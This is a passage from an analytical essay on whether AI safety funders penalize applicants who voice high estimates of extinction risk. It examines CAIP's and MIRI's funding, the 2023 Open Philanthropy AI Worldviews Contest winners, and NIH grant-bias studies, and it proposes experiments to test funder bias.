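| Competition | Longview had more promising policy proposals than its donors could pay for |
| Hearsay | Third parties had advised some funders that CAIP was not a good use of money |

The only objection to CAIP's message was that it was not frank enough about extinction. The fund manager feared that CAIP would give up honesty to gain political influence. Green-Lowe cited three recent articles in which CAIP had stated its fears openly, and got no direct answer. If funders were penalizing CAIP for being alarming, they would have objected that it was too alarming, although funders who thought so had reasons not to put that in an email.

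The objection to advocacy is partly legal. CAIP was a 501(c)(4), a type of American nonprofit that can lobby freely but whose donors get no tax deduction. Many foundations can't give to such groups at all. One former CAIP employee estimated from public grant lists that less than 3% of AI safety money goes to direct advocacy, with a plausible range of 1% to 15%. In the year Open Philanthropy refused CAIP, it recommended $11.5 million over two years, or about $5.8 million a year, to IAPS, which studies AI policy, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*. CAIP needed $1.6 million a year for its lobbying work.

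But Open Philanthropy had recommended a large contribution to another 501(c)(4), Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI is the most telling comparison for CAIP because both groups lobbied Congress about AI. ARI has a bigger team with more government experience, and it also campaigns on AI's present harms. Since the groups differed in both skill and message, we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered to Open Philanthropy. A funder that wanted experienced lobbyists would have chosen ARI, and so would a funder that was nervous about open talk of catastrophe.

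CAIP's output is also difficult to judge. In less than two years it held 406 meetings with congressional offices, hosted 20 events and appeared in 46 news stories. Three offices accepted its edits to their bills, but none of those bills passed, and Green-Lowe wouldn't name the offices because that would break Washington's norms of confidentiality. His best evidence of influence was therefore nearly as hard for an outsider to check as MIRI's private research, although the secrecy had nothing to do with fear of AI.

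CAIP was probably about as alarmed in 2025 as in 2024. In April 2025 it revised its model law to rely more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy, to appeal to Republicans. But other things had changed. Thomas Larsen, a well-connected co-founder, had left in the spring of 2024. The former employee reported that several people who knew the funders blamed CAIP's own mistakes, especially hiring too quickly. Press coverage had also begun to link AI safety lobbyists to their donors, and one commenter on the appeal thought this might have frightened some donors. That would fit Habryka's claim that Moskovitz became more careful about his reputation around this time. If so, CAIP may have lost funding because donors feared publicity, even though its message had become milder.

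### MIRI before and after it changed its work

MIRI can be compared with its earlier self, because its leaders stayed alarmed while its work changed. In 2023 it began to move from technical research to communications and governance. Since then it has published a bestselling book and a draft international agreement, and it funds only a small amount of alignment research. A dislike of paying for secret mathematics is no longer a reason to refuse MIRI money, but donors who dislike alarm have more reason to refuse than before, because MIRI now spends most of its effort spreading it.

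MIRI's work did not immediately become easier for outsiders to assess. When MIRI described its new strategy in late 2024, a reader complained that the update gave barely any details of what it had done that year. A MIRI employee replied that much of the year had gone into hiring and preparation, and that donors could reasonably wait for a proper request. MIRI thought the new work might be easier to fund because the argument for it was simpler and less technical, but it also prepared for funding to be harder to get.

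In December 2025, MIRI set out to raise $6 million. SFF offered to match the first $1.6 million from other donors. MIRI raised $1.8 million from about 350 people and received the full match, for a total of $3.4 million. That was 57% of the goal, but the fundraiser was still MIRI's largest ever.

Neither fact is strong evidence about whether donors penalize alarm about AI risk. The goal was ambitious, MIRI had not run a fundraiser for six years, and falling cryptocurrency prices had hurt some of its traditional supporters. The match also makes support look broader than it was. SFF would pay only as much as others gave, and individuals had given just $515,000 by Christmas Eve. Some of the $1.3 million that arrived the following week may have come from people who wanted to secure SFF's matching money.

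The donor list is more informative. MIRI counted 155 returning donors, who gave 62% of the money, and 195 new ones, who gave the rest. So at least some people who had paid for research were willing to pay for warnings. MIRI didn't report how many former donors didn't give again. The warnings in the book may have attracted the new donors.

In June 2026, MIRI announced $2.9 million given anonymously and $10 million from Moskovitz, which brought the total it had raised to $16.3 million. Moskovitz supplied 61% of this, and MIRI said its reserves had roughly tripled.

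MIRI's announcement doesn't make clear whether Moskovitz decided alone. If he did, his gift shows nothing about how Coefficient Giving's staff treat pessimistic applicants. It is still relevant to the claim that he avoids groups that could embarrass him. The other large donor stayed anonymous, but Moskovitz let MIRI name him as its biggest supporter just after it had publicly predicted that everyone would die.

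The before-and-after comparison would be stronger if MIRI had changed nothing but its secrecy. Its whole line of work also changed, from mathematics to a publicity campaign, and the two attract different donors. AI also advanced a great deal between 2020 and 2026, so a donor who found MIRI's warnings far-fetched in 2020 might have found them reasonable later. MIRI's recovery shows that a loudly pessimistic organization can raise a lot of money, but not that secret research had held MIRI back.

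### What disagreement between funders can show

SFF supported several organizations that other funders dropped or refused. Besides its match for MIRI, it backed CAIP before the refusals of 2025. In its 2025 round it gave AI Safety Camp $200,000, including $110,000 in matching money, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp*. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety (CAIS)* records that SFF also gave CAIS $289,000. That was less than a sixth of Open Philanthropy's exit grant.

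These grants make it unlikely that the organizations were so obviously bad that any informed funder would refuse them, but they don't show that the refusals were unfair. Jaan Tallinn, whose money SFF distributes, has long worried about extinction from AI, and a worried donor will see more value in work that matters mainly if the danger is great. SFF's method also favors applicants who excite a single recommender. Either factor could lead SFF to fund organizations that others refused, even if no other funder penalized applicants for being alarmed about AI.

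One commenter on CAIP's appeal suspected a financial motive, since many large funders own shares in AI companies or are close to people who do. The commenter wasn't confident, and noted that Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic but still funded groups that want to slow AI down.

A funder's decision can change even when its opinion of the applicant doesn't. At the Long-Term Future Fund, the manager in charge of an application scores it from −5 to +5, and others may add their scores. The fund makes the grant if the average meets a threshold, which used to be between 2.0 and 2.5 and was later raised to 2.9. An applicant with an average of 2.6 would have received a grant under the old threshold but not the new one, even with the same research, conduct and estimated risk.

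Refusals by several funders may be less damning than they look. Another commenter on CAIP's appeal was reluctant to give because all the other major funders had passed. Funders often know things that the public doesn't, and they have little reason to publish criticism. The commenter's reluctance is sensible if each funder formed its own opinion. Suppose each funder refuses 70% of good organizations and 95% of bad ones, and a donor initially thinks CAIP is equally likely to be either. After eight independent refusals, the donor should be about 92% sure that CAIP is bad.

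But CAIP heard that some funders had relied on third parties. If the eight refusals reflect only two independent opinions, which the other funders copied, the donor should be only about 65% sure. The same correction applies to critics who count refusals as evidence of prejudice. If one influential person dislikes an organization's tone and tells seven colleagues, the organization will get eight refusals and may conclude that the whole field is against it.

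## What tests would isolate a funder's response to risk estimates?

The ideal test would keep the research the same, change only how worried the applicant is, and measure whether the funder's decision changes. Nobody seems to have run such a test on an AI safety funder. The closest is Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest, in which entrants tried to change its staff's minds about AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky believes that mistaken views about AI controlled Open Philanthropy's funding, and he cited the contest as evidence. In the discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he wrote that Open Philanthropy had awarded "all of the money to critiques arguing for longer timelines and lower risk", and that this had been obvious in advance. If he is right, a funder can sincerely invite criticism and still reward only critics who argue that it should worry less.

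### How the contest worked

Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* gave entrants until the end of May 2023 to submit an essay of at least 500 words on how likely artificial general intelligence was to arrive by 2043, or how much of a threat it would pose. The contest offered two first prizes of $50,000, two second prizes of $37,500 and two third prizes of $25,000, for a total of $225,000.

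The judges were Open Philanthropy employees and contractors. One or two of them first checked that each essay was a serious entry, without knowing who had written it. Up to four judges then picked at least 24 finalists, and up to eight chose the winners. The rules mention blind grading only for the first round, so later judges may have known who wrote each essay.

Judges gave each essay two scores from 0 to 10. The first, worth 67% of the total, was for considerations that changed the judge's beliefs about AGI's arrival or its dangers. The second, worth 33%, was for clarifying the concepts involved. As written, these criteria favor neither higher nor lower estimates, since an essay that raised a judge's estimate from 10% to 30% could score as well as one that lowered it from 10% to 3%.

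The rules also excluded anything that disparaged Open Philanthropy or hurt its reputation. This is probably standard legal wording, but on a strict reading it would have disqualified much of what Yudkowsky has written about the organization.

### What the winners argued

One first prize went to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish for an essay about interest rates. People who expect to be dead or very rich soon have little reason to save, so if investors expected transformative AI, lenders could charge more. The essay uses a standard formula for the real interest rate (the rate after inflation):

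*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

Here *ρ* is how much people discount the future, including their chance of dying, *g* is economic growth, and *σ* is how strongly people prefer steady consumption. If *ρ* is 1% and *σ* is 1, raising growth from 2% to 30% raises the interest rate from 3% to 31%. The actual 30-year rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. They suggested that if markets were wrong, philanthropists could borrow cheaply and spend the money on AI safety.

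*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) won the other first prize for criticizing one argument for high risk. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in an AI's abilities that alignment methods don't keep up with. People who expect one often point out that human abilities grew enormously within a tiny fraction of evolutionary time. Pope replied that this happened because culture let people pass on what they had learned, which had previously been lost with each generation, and that AI training has no comparable waste to overcome. He still thought AI might improve very quickly by helping with AI research, but he expected that to be easier to manage.

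*Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, by Wheaton, and *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, by Freitas-Groff (2023), won the second prizes. Wheaton wrote about the danger that an AI might pretend to share its developers' goals until it could safely pursue its own. Freitas-Groff looked for comparable events, such as species dying out after humans arrived. Combining these in different ways gave average chances of about 0.03% to 4% that AGI would cause human extinction by 2070, with one in six as the highest figure. He called this a "non-speculative case for concern". A reader who started at 10% might become less worried, but one who had dismissed the danger as science fiction should become more worried.

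Michael Cohen and Alex Bates won the third prizes. Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe, and Bates combined survey forecasts of the risk. Zach Stein-Perlman objected in a comment that Bates had used the wrong kind of average and that the headline figure should have been 9.7%.

| Winner | Prize | Position on risk | Position on timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues | $50,000 | Not the main subject | Longer, unless markets are wrong |
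| Pope | $50,000 | Lower | Not the main subject |
| Wheaton | $37,500 | Lower, for one kind of failure | Not the main subject |
| Freitas-Groff | $37,500 | Mixed | Not the main subject |
| Cohen | $25,000 | Lower, for one kind of AI | Not the main subject |
| Bates | $25,000 | Lower | Not the main subject |

By this count, $137,500 went to essays arguing for lower risk, $50,000 to one that leaned toward longer timelines, and $37,500 to a mixed case. Yudkowsky was right that no money went to anyone arguing for higher risk or shorter timelines, but he overstated how uniform the winners were. Only one essay was mainly about timelines, and Freitas-Groff's could move readers either way.

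A separate prize fits his description better. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports a $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters expected slower progress and less danger than the funder's staff did. Schukraft, who ran the contest, called the results the best recent challenge to the funder's view of AI.

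### Why the winners alone prove little

Schukraft told a commenter that it wasn't surprising for the winners to be more skeptical than the staff, because the contest had sought the best challenges to the staff's views. This doesn't fully answer the charge, since an essay arguing that the risk was 80% would also have challenged a funder that put it at 10%. Perhaps the staff already knew the arguments for high risk, many of which MIRI had been making for years, and found the skeptical ones fresher. In that case, the scoring would favor skeptics even if every judge applied it fairly.

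The judges did not endorse everything in the winning essays, and sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. Schukraft could easily imagine a different panel reasonably choosing different winners. He also wrote that the essays had not moved the judges "a ton", although the contest gave two-thirds of the marks for changing beliefs. This suggests that even the winners did not score very highly on that criterion, so small differences may have decided the prizes.

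A commenter who replied to Yudkowsky had a similar impression, that Open Philanthropy was not excited about the entries. The commenter added that this was a single contest, and that Open Philanthropy would not have run it if the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had not started a similar one and then collapsed. In the FTX contest, the exchange's charitable fund put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15% if AGI arrived by 2070, and explicitly offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved this figure either down to 7% or up to 35%.

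Several readers doubted the winners' quality. Stein-Perlman thought some of their methods were doomed or their evidence was very weak. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, had already published a rebuttal of the interest-rate essay and regretted not entering it. His absence shows that the mix of entries depends on who chooses to enter and on what the judges like.

We would need to know which essays the judges turned down to tell whether they preferred reassuring ones. Five of the six winners leaned clearly toward less alarm. If half of the equally good entries were reassuring, five picked at random would all be reassuring only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If 90% were reassuring, it would happen about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

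Open Philanthropy received 135 submissions. A forum page, *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, lists 18 other essays that seem to have been entries. Judging only by their titles, at least five argued for high risk, including one by Remmelt Ellen of AI Safety Camp, and at least three argued for lower risk or slower progress. One of those three, by Ted Sanders, put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%. A commenter on the winners' announcement also mentioned an entry by Marius Hobbhahn that argued for shorter timelines than Ajeya Cotra's report. So the judges had essays arguing for high risk to choose from, and arguing for lower risk or slower progress was not enough to win. But authors chose whether to post their entries on the forum, and the essays' quality can't be judged from their titles.

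Even a complete list would not show how the funder treats organizations. A judge might enjoy a clever skeptical essay and still prefer to fund researchers who worry about AI risk. The judges also didn't have to worry about press coverage, pleasing a donor, or whether the funder could work with an essay's author for three years.

### How researchers have studied bias in science funding

Researchers who study science funding have long faced the same problem with other traits, such as race. Ginther and colleagues (2011) examined 83,188 applications to the US National Institutes of Health and found that Black applicants were 13 percentage points less likely than white applicants to win a grant. The gap was still 10 points after the researchers adjusted for education, training, earlier grants, publications and employer.

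This study was possible because NIH keeps records of the applications it refuses. An AI safety funder could use its own files to make a similar comparison between alarmed and moderate applicants with similar publications and experience. The result would still be ambiguous, because any remaining gap might come from something the files don't record, and adjusting for publications could hide part of the effect of alarm.

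Hoppe and colleagues (2019) divided the NIH process into six stages to find where the funding gap for Black scientists arose. They found differences at three stages: the choice of topic, the reviewers' decision about whether to discuss an application, and the score it received. Black scientists more often proposed research on communities and populations, which won grants less often than research on basic biological mechanisms. Topic choice accounted for over 20% of the gap.

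When Lauer and colleagues (2021) reanalyzed the data, they found that certain topics did worse mainly because NIH assigned them to institutes that funded a smaller share of their applications. Reviewers scored these topics about as well as others, so the difference in funding doesn't show that reviewers disliked them.

In AI safety, the choice of agenda corresponds to the choice of topic. If proposals for foundations research are rejected more often than proposals for experiments on existing models, and pessimists submit more of them, a funder could calculate how much of the pessimists' lower success rate this explains. It should also check whether foundations proposals go to a program with less money. Counting how many pessimistic and moderate applicants reach each stage would show whether the gap appears when staff decide whom to contact, during the investigation, or at the final decision.

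Boudreau and colleagues (2016) ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 evaluators. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise and to highly novel ones. Because assignment was random, the evaluators' choice of what to read could not explain the first result. The second result is less certain because the study did not randomize novelty, and the most novel proposals may have been worse in other ways.

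To test whether its own beliefs about risk affect its grants, a funder could ask each reviewer for a risk estimate, then assign proposals at random. If reviewers who put the risk at 5% consistently scored the same foundations proposals lower than reviewers who put it at 60%, the difference would have to come from the reviewers. Their beliefs about risk would be the likely explanation, though the two groups may also differ in training.

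### A test with identical proposals

Researchers could test how funders respond to an *applicant's* risk estimate by writing several realistic proposals and making two versions of each. The versions would be identical except that the applicant mentions a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction in one and a 90% chance in the other. Reviewers would be randomly assigned a version, decide whether to fund the project, and give separate scores for technical merit, relevance and communication. If they approved the 90% version much less often, secrecy or a strange agenda couldn't explain the difference, because both versions would be equally secretive and propose the same work.

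In a close precedent, Forscher and colleagues (2019) changed the lead scientist's name on 48 real NIH proposals to suggest a different race or gender. They asked 412 scientists to review three proposals each and found little or no bias, but warned that bias might still exist at other stages of the grant process. An AI safety version would have the same limitation, since it would not measure whom staff choose to contact or which projects they expect a donor to dislike.

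The main obstacle is the number of reviews. Suppose reviewers approve 60% of proposals in the moderate version, and we want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45%, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of reviews needed for each version is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. The two approval rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂. If they are 0.60 and 0.45, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4875 / 0.0225, or about 170 reviews per version and 340 in total.

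| Approval falls from 60% to | Reviews needed per version |
|---|---|
| 30% | about 40 |
| 45% | about 170 |
| 50% | about 385 |
| 55% | about 1,530 |

The real field offers much less data. A comparison of ten pessimistic and ten moderate organizations could reliably detect only a very large penalty, such as a fall in approval from 60% to about 10%. The organizations would also differ in staff, agendas and openness, unlike the two versions of a proposal.

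Finding 340 independent reviewers would be hard too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round had twelve recommenders, and at most eight people judged the final round of Open Philanthropy's contest. Asking each person for several reviews would help only partly, because a generous reviewer tends to be generous every time. If each reviewer reads four proposals, all in the same version, and decisions by the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.2, the test needs 1.6 times as many reviews, or 544, from 136 people. Showing each reviewer a mixture of versions would require fewer reviews, but reviewers might notice the pattern and guess the test's purpose.

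Using scores instead of yes-or-no decisions would reduce the number of reviews needed. If reviewers approve whatever scores above a fixed line, and scores follow a bell curve, a fall in the approval rate from 60% to 45% is a shift of about 0.38 standard deviations. Detecting this shift takes about 110 reviews per version. Researchers outside the funders could supply many of these reviews, but they might be more or less tolerant of alarming risk estimates than the people who make the funding decisions.

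The average can also hide responses that cancel out. If half the reviewers cut their approval rate from 60% to 45% when an applicant is alarmed about risk, and the other half raise theirs from 60% to 75%, the overall rate stays at 60%. Recording each reviewer's own risk estimate beforehand would reveal this split, though the test would then need enough reviewers with high and low estimates.

### Reviewers who recognize the applicant

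In such a small field, reviewers may think they know who wrote a proposal. If a proposal combines a 90% risk estimate with mathematics about ideal reasoners, many would think of MIRI and judge MIRI's record instead of the proposal. Removing names only partly solves this. In an experiment with 1,200 NIH applications, Nakamura and colleagues (2021) found that hiding applicants' identities made them harder, but not impossible, to guess. Hiding them also halved the gap in scores between white and Black applicants.

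A test could use fictional newcomers with ordinary research plans, and ask reviewers at the end whom they thought they were reviewing. The analysts should decide in advance what to do with the answers. If they drop everyone who guessed MIRI, they will mostly lose reviewers who saw the version with the 90% risk estimate, and the two groups of reviewers will no longer be comparable. It would be safer to keep everyone in the main analysis and report the guesses separately.

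A fictional newcomer who writes "90%" on a form is unlikely to embarrass a donor, so the test could show no penalty for high risk estimates even if funders do penalize loud public warnings. In a second experiment, both versions of the application could contain the same 90% estimate, with only one mentioning that the applicant often gives alarming interviews.

A funder could avoid using fake proposals by asking every real applicant for a risk estimate, then randomly showing or hiding the answer when staff review the application. If applicants with high estimates succeeded less often when staff could see their answers, the disclosure would be the cause. Detecting a fall in their success rate from 60% to 45% would take about 340 such applicants, so most funders would need several years or would have to pool their results. Applicants would also have to believe they could safely answer honestly,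 or those with high estimates would write a lower number.

### Cheaper evidence that funders could release

The quickest step would be to publish the scores from the 2023 contest. The rules required judges to score every serious entry on both criteria, so the scores should already exist. Coefficient Giving could release them without names, and two outside readers who hadn't seen the scores could label each essay as arguing for more or less alarm. With 60 essays in each group, a difference in scores of about half a standard deviation would be detectable. That difference might still reflect quality, but outsiders would know what the judges had to choose from.

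For ordinary grants, the most useful change would be for reviewers to score merit, relevance and communication separately before they discuss a proposal. Outsiders who saw the scores could then tell a refusal over relevance from one over tone. Because relevance depends on the reviewer's view of the risk, reviewers could score it twice, first assuming that alignment is moderately hard and then that it is very hard. If the funder refuses a foundations proposal that got 1 on the first assumption and 10 on the second, outsiders can see that the funder's forecast mattered more than any doubt about the research. If the proposal got 1 and 2, the funder thought the work would be of little use either way.

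Funders could also publish refusals without names, grouped by type of research and by the applicant's public risk estimate. This would provide the missing success rates, but the field is so small that readers could easily identify an applicant from an entry such as "one foundations group with a risk estimate above 90%". A funder could merge small categories, or let an independent researcher analyze the full records in confidence. Applicants could pool their refusals without the funders' help, but those who feel badly treated would be the most likely to contribute.

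Finally, funders could write down before a round what would count for or against an applicant, including whether a high risk estimate matters. Some criteria may be too sensitive to publish, such as a donor's dislike of certain publicity. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* wished that people would publish hashes of beliefs they can't share openly. A hash is a short code calculated from a document. It doesn't reveal the text, but if the funder later releases the document, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed.
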